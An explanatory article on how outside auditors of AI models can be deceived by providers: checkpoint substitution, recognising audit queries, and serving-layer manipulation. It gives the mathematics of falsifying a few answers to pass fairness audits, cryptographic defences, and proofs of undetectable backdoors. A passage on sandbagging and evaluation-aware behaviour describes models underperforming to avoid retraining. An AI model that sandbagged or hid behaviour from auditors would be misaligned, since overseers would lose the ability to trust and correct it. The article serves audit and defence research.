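# Auditing an AI model without inside access: how a provider can deceive the auditor, and what access or proof would prevent it

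## What an outside auditor can and cannot see

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI model, or of the organisation that built it, against criteria fixed in advance. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the builder's own claims. Customers, regulators and insurers rely on audits because they cannot examine the model themselves, but the auditor often has little more access than they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that most outside assessments draw on public information and publicly available products. In practice the auditor sends questions to a system and reads the answers, while the company that runs the system controls what produces them.

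The international standards body ISO, in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging it against set criteria. Records and statements count as audit evidence only if someone can verify them. An organisation that audits itself conducts a first-party audit, a customer or other interested party conducts a second-party audit, and an independent certifier or public authority conducts a third-party audit. Even if a provider (the organisation that develops a model and controls what the auditor sees) tests its own model for months with full access, the result is at best a first-party audit. Brundage and colleagues note that company statements rest on inside knowledge but carry a conflict of interest, while outsiders free of that conflict often lack the access they need to assess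 the risk. Their definition of a frontier AI audit therefore requires access to non-public information. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also classify auditors by who hires them. They call a hired firm an external auditor and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the audited organisation did not engage.

Suppose a bank wants a language model to answer customers' questions about loans. The provider shows it a certificate from an outside firm, which tested the model in March and found that it treated applicants alike and kept account data private. The bank has little other evidence. In their April 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still describe validation and continued monitoring of vendor models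 as sound practice. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI. So the bank relies on the certificate, which exposes it to the audit gap, the difference between what the firm tested in March and what the bank believes the certificate covers.

### From checkpoint to customer

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, inspect it and alter it. Developers save many versions of the model during training, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, for example to teach it to refuse harmful requests or to talk about mortgages, and each round produces new checkpoints.

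A host then loads one checkpoint onto its servers and runs it for customers. The serving layer surrounds the weights and includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not see), filters on questions and answers, routing rules that may send a question to a different model, and settings for numerical precision and word sampling. Finally, an application, here the bank's chat window, passes the answer to a person.

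One company may fill all these roles, or several may share them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give examples of both. OpenAI was the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, while Mistral developed Mistral Large and Microsoft hosted it on Azure. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a cloud company or the application's maker can host the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents such arrangements as directed graphs, in which a flaw in one component can spread to every component downstream.

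*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in an AI model's supply chain can add its own system prompt, often without the others knowing. If a bank's assistant begins to treat some customers worse, the bank cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one, or the two together. Although the bank knows its customers and the developer knows how the model was trained, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no one in the chain has a complete picture of the system.

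More questions will not necessarily help. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof. A language model writes by assigning a probability P(w | x) to each possible next word w, given the text x so far. (Strictly, w is a token, a word or piece of a word.) The serving layer can adjust these probabilities with a score s(w) and a strength λ before it picks a word:

P′(w | x) ∝ P(w | x) · exp(λ · s(w))

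Suppose the operator wants the service to follow a different set of probabilities, Q. Setting λ · s(w) equal to log(Q(w | x) / P(w | x)) cancels P and leaves exactly Q, as long as every word with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. A different model whose own probabilities are Q would give the same answers equally often, so no number of questions could distinguish the two. This is acceptable if the auditor only wants to know how the service behaves today, but not if the bank plans to run the weights on its own servers, because the good behavior that the certificate was based on may have come from a layer that the provider keeps.

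### Five points where the tested and the used system can part

The provider may submit one checkpoint for audit and sell another. Developers keep many checkpoints at once, including variants from later training, preview builds for partners, and versions for particular customers. The auditor's finding about the checkpoint it tested remains true but misleads anyone who assumes it covers the others, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Serving a different or altered model under the audited name is called model substitution.

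Even with the right checkpoint in place, the provider may recognise the auditor's questions from an account name, a network address or the use of a well-known test set. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) write in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that audits in regulatory settings are usually declared or easy to detect. A provider that knows which questions count can answer those differently, and formal results show that it may need to change only a few answers.

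A hidden trigger works even if the provider cannot tell the auditor from other users. It is a secret input pattern, such as an odd phrase in a loan application, that makes the model behave differently only when it appears. The auditor can have the right weights and honest answers to every question and still miss the trigger, because none of the questions contained the pattern. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes the same limit in its mathematical model of an audit, where the deployed system must match the answers the auditor recorded but may give any answer to other inputs.

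The serving layer can also differ between testing and use, even when the weights are identical. Brundage and colleagues list changes that look modest but can materially alter the risk, including a new tool, a looser filter, or new routing rules for some users or times of day. An auditor's findings from a staging copy therefore may not apply to the deployed service.

Lastly, the model may change after the audit. The provider might update it, a downstream host might compress the weights to save memory, or the bank might fine-tune it on its own correspondence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The model can also change during the audit. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

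### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of auditor access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and experiment on the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, training data, deployment details and the provider's internal test results. With a variant the paper calls "de facto" white-box access, the auditor runs white-box experiments on the provider's machines but cannot copy the weights. This supports almost all the same techniques as full white-box access.

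The case for going beyond black-box access begins with attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An auditor who can only question the model has to guess at them. With the weights, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would push the model towards failure, and use them to search for attacks. Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because no word lies halfway between two others, but workable methods exist. The auditor can also change the model's internal activations directly. Some failures, including those caused by hidden triggers, may be easier to provoke this way than with any phrase an auditor would think to type.

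Interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, offers a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model slants its answers to match its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it does not. Showing that the model's activations contain no information about whether the user is liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence, because the model would need that information to slant its answers. The researchers concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

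Safety training often hides a harmful ability without removing it, and fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples can bring the ability back. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can therefore test for harmful abilities that remain in its weights. This matters to the bank because it intends to do its own fine-tuning.

Outside-the-box access lets the auditor scrutinise how the provider built the model. The auditor can check the training data for biased or planted material, search documents for signs that the developers took shortcuts, and use internal test results to decide where to look next.

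Most of this argument concerns flaws in the model that the auditor has in hand, although Casper and colleagues do note that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on them. Whether the auditor has the right model is a further question. Judged by the techniques each kind of access permits, the coverage of the five points is uneven:

| Point of divergence | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
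|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another checkpoint submitted | Only by comparison with answers from ordinary customer accounts | Same comparison, more sensitive | Shows what the submitted weights do, not which weights customers get | Release and deployment records may name the version |
| Auditor's questions recognised | Only if some questions pass as a customer's | Little more | Avoids the problem when the auditor runs the weights itself | Code and routing rules may reveal it |
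| Hidden trigger | Mostly by luck | Slightly better odds | Better odds, no guarantee | Training data may contain it |
| Serving layer differs | Only by comparison with the live service | Same comparison, more sensitive | Not unless access extends to the layer | System prompts and settings may show it |
| Later change | Only by repeated tests | Same, more sensitive | Only by repeated access | Change logs, while access lasts |

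White-box access is most useful against hidden triggers, but it does little to establish which model is in service. An audit firm could examine the weights for a month and issue a flawless report on a checkpoint that the bank never receives. Someone has to check that the running service uses the examined weights, either by comparing the two statistically or through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what it has loaded. Outside-the-box access provides some evidence on all five points, but most of that evidence comes from the provider's own records.

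Some practitioners think the demand for deeper access is misplaced. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by a blogger who audits algorithms professionally, answers Casper and colleagues point by point. The blogger argues that an audit should determine whether a system harms people and leave the reasons to the engineers who repair it. The blogger's audits use all the available historical data on how the system treated actual people, rather than invented questions. These records have the advantage of coming from the system in use, with its own checkpoint and serving layer. But the company supplies them, so their reliability depends on its honesty, and a bank choosing a new model has no such records yet.

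Cen and Alur take a position in between. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, since it protects trade secrets, is easy to repeat and works on any kind of model. They also argue that its evidence can be "definitively attributed to the AI system", which they think is less true of other evidence. This is right about the system that answered the auditor, but a different system may answer the bank's customers. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions and that auditors will often need to supplement these tests.

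### Deceit, drift and the model itself

Of the five points, only special answers for a recognised auditor and, in most cases, a planted trigger require bad faith. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a gap that requires no deceit. The vendor of a language model that runs on users' own devices made its claims about a private version with a specialised add-on, while outside developers could ship only the general base model. Nobody outside the company could check the claims, and they did not carry over to the model developers could ship.

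Drift and deceit can look the same to the bank, because in both cases the assistant does not behave as the certificate led the bank to expect. An update or a compressed copy should change the answers for an auditor and a customer on the same service alike, so a difference that appears only when the auditor asks is hard to explain innocently (though providers do route customers differently by region or price). An honest provider can deal with drift by recording versions and announcing changes, but an auditor facing a dishonest provider needs evidence that the provider could not have arranged. Brundage and colleagues expect short audits with limited access to catch some honest errors but miss intentional concealment, because the auditor in such audits largely takes the company's statements at face value.

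The model can also be the source of the deception. Sandbagging is when an AI system deliberately underperforms on a test, for instance to avoid retraining. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and Bishop (2025) proved that a perfectly rational agent will sandbag in a simplified setting where it repeatedly chooses among options and its survival depends on its scores. They also built a statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, but they tried it on simulations of such agents, not on language models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) warns that a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being watched. The paper examines audits in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test, and it cites earlier work in which 95% of such audits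 came out as less realistic than matching records of real use.

In such a case the provider may be honest and use the same weights in the test and in the bank's service. Remote attestation would confirm that the right model was running but would not reveal the problem. White-box experiments might reveal it, but they would not detect a provider swapping the model afterwards. A provider could also combine the two kinds of deception by training a model to recognise audits and behave well in them. The behaviour would then be encoded in the weights just as if the model had picked it up unprompted, and the auditor would need the training records to determine who was responsible.

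## Mathematical results: how few answers a provider must change to pass

Most of the mathematics on deceiving an auditor concerns classifiers, which are simpler than the bank's chat assistant because they only answer yes or no, for example to a loan application. Godinot and colleagues describe the audit of a classifier as a game between an auditor and a dishonest provider. The auditor sends the provider n applications from two groups, such as men and women, and uses the answers to work out what share of each group the model approves. The difference between the two shares is the demographic parity gap, and the provider passes if the gap is no larger than a threshold ε.

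The provider in this game does not change its model. It computes the honest answers, works out the gap, and changes some answers before sending them to the auditor, while customers still get the honest ones. It must therefore know which questions come from the auditor, as Meta reportedly did with regulators' searches of its advertising library. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider demographic parity the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on how often the answer is yes, not on whether it is right.

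### Two answers in four hundred

Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of answers m that the provider must change satisfies

m ≥ (|d| − ε) · n_min

where d is the true gap on the auditor's questions and n_min is the size of the smaller group. The proof is short. Changing one answer moves the approval rate of one group only, by one divided by the size of that group. A single change can therefore reduce the gap by at most 1/n_min. The provider has to bring the gap down by |d| − ε in total, and dividing this by 1/n_min gives the bound, rounded up to a whole number.

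Suppose the auditor sends 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and fails any model whose approval rates for the two groups differ by more than 5 percentage points. The model approves 120 of the men (60%) and 108 of the women (54%), a gap of 6 points. To pass, the provider must reduce the gap by 1 point, which takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers. It reports two of the refused women as approved, which raises the women's approval rate to 110 out of 200, or 55%. The provider loses no money on the false approvals because it doesn't make loans based on audit answers.

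Passing is even easier when the groups differ in size. If only 40 of the 400 applications come from women, each changed answer moves their approval rate by 2.5 points. A provider that is 5 points over the threshold needs two changes, compared with ten if the groups were equal.

### Questions with known answers

An auditor can try to catch false answers with canaries, audit questions whose true answer it already knows. If the provider changes m of the n answers and the auditor has planted k canaries, Godinot and colleagues put the probability of catching the provider at

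1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from any other question. Each canary has a chance of q·m/n of exposing a false answer, and the provider escapes only if all k of them fail to.

With 20 canaries that the provider cannot recognise (q = 1), the auditor has a 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%, chance of catching a provider that changes two of 400 answers. If the provider changes 20 answers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Canaries therefore work reasonably well against a provider that must change many answers to pass, but badly against one that is just over the threshold. To catch two changes with 95% probability, the auditor would have to know the true answers to 311 of its 400 questions already, which would make most of the audit unnecessary.

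The "true answer" to a canary is the one the provider gives its customers, which may be wrong. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could obtain canaries by paying crowd workers to label questions, or by sending questions through the provider's public service beforehand. Only the public service reliably yields the model's own answers. One classifier in their experiments was right 66% of the time, so an auditor who checked it against correct labels would wrongly accuse an honest provider on about one canary in three. The public service helps only if it is open to everyone and the provider does not recognise the auditor there.

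Garcia Bourrée and colleagues allow for honest mistakes. Their auditor holds a set of labelled examples and accuses the provider only if its answers disagree with the labels more often than some tolerance. They prove that this check is useless if the provider knows the labels, because it can then choose answers that are both fair and within the tolerance. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could fail the provider without asking it anything. The labels must therefore stay private. A provider that cannot see them does best to start from its honest answers and change as few as it can to make them fair.

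The auditor's chance of noticing the manipulation depends on how large the gap between the groups is in its own labels, relative to how far it allows the provider's answers to differ from those labels. If the labels show no gap, the chance is zero, because closing the gap in the provider's answers also brings them closer to the labels. If the labels show a large gap and the tolerance is tight, the provider cannot look fair without exceeding the tolerance.

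Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested how much unfairness a provider could hide. They trained models to predict employment from US census records and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities, and used four standard methods for repairing unfair models to falsify audit answers. The provider could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. For smiles, the amount it could hide without detection fell to zero as the auditor's sample grew towards 5,000, because good models rarely get smiles wrong and the auditor could set a tight tolerance for errors. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some of the gap even when samples were large, because the auditor had to allow for the errors an honest model would make.

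### Hiding which questions count

Godinot and colleagues propose to keep the audit questions secret. The auditor and the provider first agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then draws 400 at random, retrieves only those answers, and computes the gap as before. Encryption hides from the provider which 400 answers the auditor retrieved, so the provider cannot concentrate its false answers on them.

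This relies on private information retrieval, which *Amora* (2026), a paper on private search, defines as fetching a record from a server's database without revealing to the server which record it is. The provider arranges its answers in a square table D. To read an answer in column j, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a single 1 in position j and encrypts it. Multiplying the table by this list picks out column j, and the provider can do this without decrypting the list. The auditor decrypts the result and reads the answer it wanted. The scheme's security depends on the learning-with-errors assumption that, given a random table A, nobody can feasibly distinguish As + e from random numbers, where s is a secret list of numbers and e is a little random noise.

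The provider must also be unable to change its answers once retrieval has begun. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026) explains how VeriSimplePIR, the scheme used here, prevents this. During set-up, the provider sends a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint that fits only one table. The auditor also obtains Z = CD, the product of a challenge table C and the provider's table D. When the provider later answers a query u with v = Du, the auditor checks that Cv = Zu. A reply computed from a different table would almost certainly fail this check.

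A provider that wants to pass now has to change answers without knowing which ones matter. According to the main theorem, it will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

(|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) · N_min

answers in the right direction, where d_C is the gap in the candidate set and N_min is the size of the smaller group there. N_min takes the place of n_min because the provider has to spread its changes over all the candidates. The square root is a safety margin. The gap in a random sample will differ somewhat from the gap in the set it came from, so a careful provider overcorrects in case of an unlucky draw. The size of the margin follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average.

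The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, not necessarily the minimum. Take 2,000 candidates, half men and half women, with the same 6-point gap as before. A cautious provider might remove the gap altogether, which takes 60 changes, or 3% of the answers. Twenty canaries would then catch it 46% of the time, up from 10% in the ordinary audit. But a provider that accepts roughly even odds of passing can stop at the 5-point threshold, which takes only 10 changes, or 0.5% of the answers. That is the same proportion as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries are no more likely to catch it. Because the chance of detection depends on the proportion of false answers rather than the number, a larger candidate set does not help by itself. It helps when the provider changes a larger share of the answers to guard against an unlucky draw.

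In this example, with 200 people from each group, a provider with no gap would fail more than one audit in five by chance, and the dishonest one would pass about two in five without changing anything. A larger sample would reduce the role of chance, but it would also shrink the safety margin, giving the provider less reason to overcorrect.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to classifiers that they had trained on records of credit-card defaults, reoffending and hateful posts. In each case the provider wanted to hide half of its gap, and the candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. Three of their seven comparisons show the range of results:

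| Data and groups compared | Smaller group's share | True gap (points) | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden questions | Caught by 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Caught by 50 canaries, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, by gender | 40% | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 34% | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 8% | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

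Hiding the questions roughly doubled the detection rate in most cases, but the design of the test largely explains this. In all seven comparisons the safety margin was larger than the threshold, so the theorem could not guarantee the provider the 80% chance of passing it wanted. The researchers instead counted the changes needed to remove the gap completely. Removing the whole gap takes twice the proportion of false answers as removing half of it, so the canaries are about twice as likely to catch one. The last row shows that with a small minority and a small gap, even 50 canaries catch almost nothing under either method.

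Retrieval is fast. On a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, a retrieval took around one millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. On an 8 GiB table it took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude set-up, and the provider also has to produce answers for the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues add that the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider worried about trade secrets. In the basic scheme, however, the auditor decrypts a whole column of the table to read one answer, so keeping the other answers secret seems to require an extra step.

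A more serious limitation is that the provider knows the candidate set. It can treat those 2,000 applicants fairly and everyone else as it likes, and the digest proves only that it did not change its answers midway. Only the canaries link the committed answers to the ones customers receive, and only if the auditor collected them from the public service. The candidates must also resemble the people who apply. The researchers would prefer a system that runs the model on encrypted questions, with no shared list, but they consider it too slow for now. Others replace questioning with cryptographic proofs of fairness. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that all these defences depend on an honest auditor. An auditor who colludes with the provider can reveal in advance which questions it will draw.

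### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer every question honestly and replace the model afterwards. The new model only has to repeat the recorded answers, in case the auditor asks the same questions again. Yan and Zhang (2022) were the first to analyse this case, in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap is within a chosen margin of the true gap for every model the provider could switch to.

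Random sampling can produce an accurate estimate that is not manipulation-proof. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the model always refuses one group and may treat members of the other in any way. About two dozen random questions are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. But if the second group has 10,000 members and the auditor has asked the model about 5,000 of them, the provider can switch from refusing the other 5,000 to approving them, which moves the gap by 50 points.

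An auditor can do better if it knows what type of model the provider uses. Suppose the model scores applicants on a few features and approves everyone above a fixed line. Each answer then rules out many possible lines, so a well-chosen series of questions leaves the provider few models that fit its answers. Yan and Zhang describe a deterministic strategy with the best possible worst case. At every step, the auditor asks the question that minimises the number of further questions needed in the worst case, and it stops once all the models that fit the answers have nearly the same gap. Computing how many questions this strategy needs is intractable, even approximately, so they also provide a randomised algorithm that is practical for simple models but needs somewhat more questions.

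Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that no way of choosing questions beats random sampling if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. Before the audit, the gap between the two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. The audit narrows the range open to the provider by the fraction of the first group that the auditor has asked about plus the fraction of the second. An auditor who has asked about a tenth of each group has only reduced the range to 1.8.

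*Fairness Auditing* adds a formula for how much the provider can widen the gap after the audit. Let N be the number of people whose answers the provider would change to widen it. These are the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other. If the auditor can ask B questions and the larger group has s members, the provider can always raise the gap by at least (N − B)/s. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women have approval rates of 60% and 54%. There are 2,000 refused men and 2,700 approved women, so N is 4,700. Even if the auditor chooses its 400 questions as well as possible, the provider can afterwards add 4,300/5,000, or 86 percentage points, to the gap, raising it from 6 points to 92.

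No lender would go that far, and the formula assumes a provider that can choose any answers, while trained models have less freedom. The same researchers tested logistic regression and neural networks, and the gap grew by less than in this worst case, though larger audits still did not eliminate the problem. Godinot and colleagues (2024) tested how much accuracy a provider loses by making its model hard to audit. They trained four kinds of classifier, from linear models to boosted decision trees, under hundreds of different settings. On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best accuracy on new data also produced models that were easy to audit. A dishonest provider could instead pick the settings that made the audit hardest, which in most cases lowered accuracy by less than 1%. They concluded that regulators should have more than black-box access or should require certificates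 that a model is fair. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, likewise found that inside access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers.

Inside access does not reveal everything either. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a provider that searches through many candidate models and submits one with favourable results, without lying or swapping models. An auditor with the training data and code would notice hand-edited weights but probably not the selection, because running the same code on the same data reproduces the submitted model. The evidence is in the record of rejected models, which the provider has little reason to volunteer.

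### From yes-or-no answers to language models

The flipping bound applies to a chat assistant whenever the auditor reduces each response to a yes or a no. For example, an auditor might send the bank's assistant 400 loan enquiries that differ only in the customer's name, and record whether the assistant encourages the customer to apply. The arithmetic is the same, so two altered responses can hide one percentage point. For a simple rate, such as the share of harmful requests an assistant carries out, each altered response moves the rate by 1/n, so hiding one point in 400 responses takes four changes. The proof requires only a limit on how far one answer can move the score, and Godinot and colleagues use this to extend their results to a measure that compares approval rates among qualified applicants only.

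Canaries are less reliable with language models because random word sampling can lead an honest provider to give different responses to the same question. A single mismatch therefore proves little. The auditor would have to ask each canary several times, both openly and as an ordinary customer, and compare how often each kind of response appears.

Private retrieval could in principle handle text. An 8 GiB table would hold about two million responses of 4 KiB each. But the two sides have to write all the questions in advance, which rules out conversations where the next question depends on the last response. People often use chat assistants this way, and testers often look for weaknesses this way. Someone also has to grade the responses, and the provider can dispute a grade more easily than a yes-or-no answer.

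The results on manipulation-proof auditing are of little use to an auditor of language models. A lender has a finite number of applicants, so an auditor can test the lender's model on a known fraction of them. But people could type so many different texts into a chat window that any audit covers almost none of them, and the theorems then place almost no limit on what the provider can do outside the audit. The provider does not even need to train a model to behave differently under audit, because it can recognise the recorded questions in the serving layer and return stored responses.

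A long response, however, carries much more information than a yes or a no. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) examines a host that charges roughly by the word and secretly fine-tunes its model to write longer responses. The auditor calculates how probable each response would be under the advertised model and under a comparison model. With Qwen3-8B, a small language model, every test in the study detected the change after about one response, but some tests also raised false alarms against the honest model in 8% to 20% of cases. The auditor needs the advertised model to calculate the probabilities, and the method works because the fine-tuning affected nearly everything the model wrote. If a provider alters only two responses in 400, the other 398 are exactly what the advertised model would have produced.

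Audits therefore depend heavily on their assumptions about how often a provider cheats. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing hosted language models, assumes that the host wants to save money or inflate bills, and that a cheating host misbehaves on at least 10% of queries. This is plausible for a host that substitutes a cheaper model, since cheating on a few queries would save it almost nothing. If the auditor can check individual queries conclusively, 30 random checks will expose such a host 96% of the time. But a provider that wants to pass a fairness audit may need to falsify no more than 0.5% of its answers, and the same 30 checks would expose it only 14% of the time.

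Rare behaviour causes a similar difficulty even when the provider is honest. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a language model that is tested on text with very little toxic language, then used by some customers whose messages contain almost nothing else. If a fraction p of test inputs brings out the bad behaviour, an auditor who samples at random needs ln(1/η)/p questions to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For behaviour that appears on one test input in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 questions. Srivastava also proves that choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the inputs that cause the behaviour follow no pattern the auditor could discover.

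## Mathematical results: hidden triggers and the limits of inspection

A hidden trigger is behaviour that someone has deliberately made rare. Suppose the bank buys a loan-approval model that approves any application whose details pass a secret 128-bit check. A random application passes with probability 2^−128, so by the same sampling formula, an auditor would need to try about 10^39 random applications for a 95% chance of seeing one pass.

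*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that choosing questions cleverly does not help an auditor find a well-made trigger, and that for some simple kinds of model, reading the weights does not help either. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key and sells refused applicants a few small edits, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that turn a refusal into an approval. The bank's accuracy tests do not detect the trigger, because ordinary applications almost never contain those edits.

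### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a model h. The malicious provider's procedure produces a model h̃ and a key, and with the key the provider can alter an input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The trigger is undetectable if every efficient test A gives nearly the same verdicts on both models:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

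Here A outputs 1 to indicate that the model contains a trigger, and n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The limit on running time matters because an auditor with unlimited computing power could try every input.

The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on A's access to the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, since an auditor who has the weights can also query the model.

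The definition covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet. It also depends on the training method, because h̃ only has to resemble what honest training with that method would have produced.

### A trigger that no question finds

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The signer uses a private signing key to produce a valid signature for any message, and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

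The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the provider wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. To find an input on which the two models differ, an auditor would have to forge a signature. So if nobody can forge signatures, every question the auditor can feasibly find gets the same answer the original model would give. Basing each question on earlier answers doesn't help, because the auditor learns nothing about the signing key from them.

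A secret password would also prevent guessing, but anyone who read the weights could find and use it. The signature version puts only the verification key in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that an auditor with the weights may notice the part of the model that checks signatures. The auditor still could not produce an input that sets it off, and an applicant who had bought one altered application could not use it to make another.

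The theorem applies to any model, however it was trained, as long as its inputs have room for a signature. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It doesn't depend on a particular signature scheme, so if someone broke one, the provider could switch to another. The formal proof covers models that output a class or a number, but the reasoning also applies to the bank's chat assistant, because a customer's message has enough room for a signature. A provider that also hosts the assistant could put the signature check in the serving layer instead of the weights.

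### Weights that do not reveal the trigger

The white-box result concerns a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier Features is a training method from 2007 that produces a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The method picks the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. An honest provider draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution. The malicious provider draws them from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction, the key. Adding the key to an application shifts every cosine by half a period, plus some whole number of periods and a tiny error. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision.

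To detect the trigger, an auditor would have to distinguish the two distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their theorem assumes that no quantum computer can solve these problems efficiently in the worst case, as does much of post-quantum cryptography. They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. That result assumes that nobody can efficiently find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph (the planted clique problem).

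With Random Fourier Features, the provider can run the agreed code on the agreed data and tamper only with the random number generator. It can even show the auditor the random numbers afterwards. So, at least for these models, checking the code, data and weights is not enough.

Few people would deploy such models today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs apply only to models with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula. The trigger is also easy to copy, because subtracting an original application from its altered version reveals the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that anyone can efficiently find more effective manipulations of the lattice-based model without the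 key. The key therefore gives the provider no real advantage over other attackers, although the auditor still cannot detect the backdoor.

### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be fixed, random and compress its input into fewer numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trigger is a secret pattern. Adding it to any input changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the pattern can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that differ this much but produce nearly the same output.

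Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could distinguish the altered model from an honest one only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the number of outputs. This advantage is small only if the first layer compresses heavily. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57. The researchers left the exact figure for such cases to future work, so the theorem gives little assurance that the alteration in the demonstration is undetectable.

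In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that a provider using any training method that ends with obfuscation can hide a trigger that even an auditor with the weights cannot detect. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is extremely hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or training data. They extended the construction to language models on the assumption that there is a suitable steganographic function, one that hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

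They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the required form of obfuscation far from practical. The theorem also compares the altered model with an honest model that has itself been obfuscated. An auditor could therefore avoid this problem by refusing obfuscated models, though a provider might object to protect its trade secrets. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to avoid such special constructions by using directions that a modern network has already learned, but its claim of undetectability rests on a conjecture.

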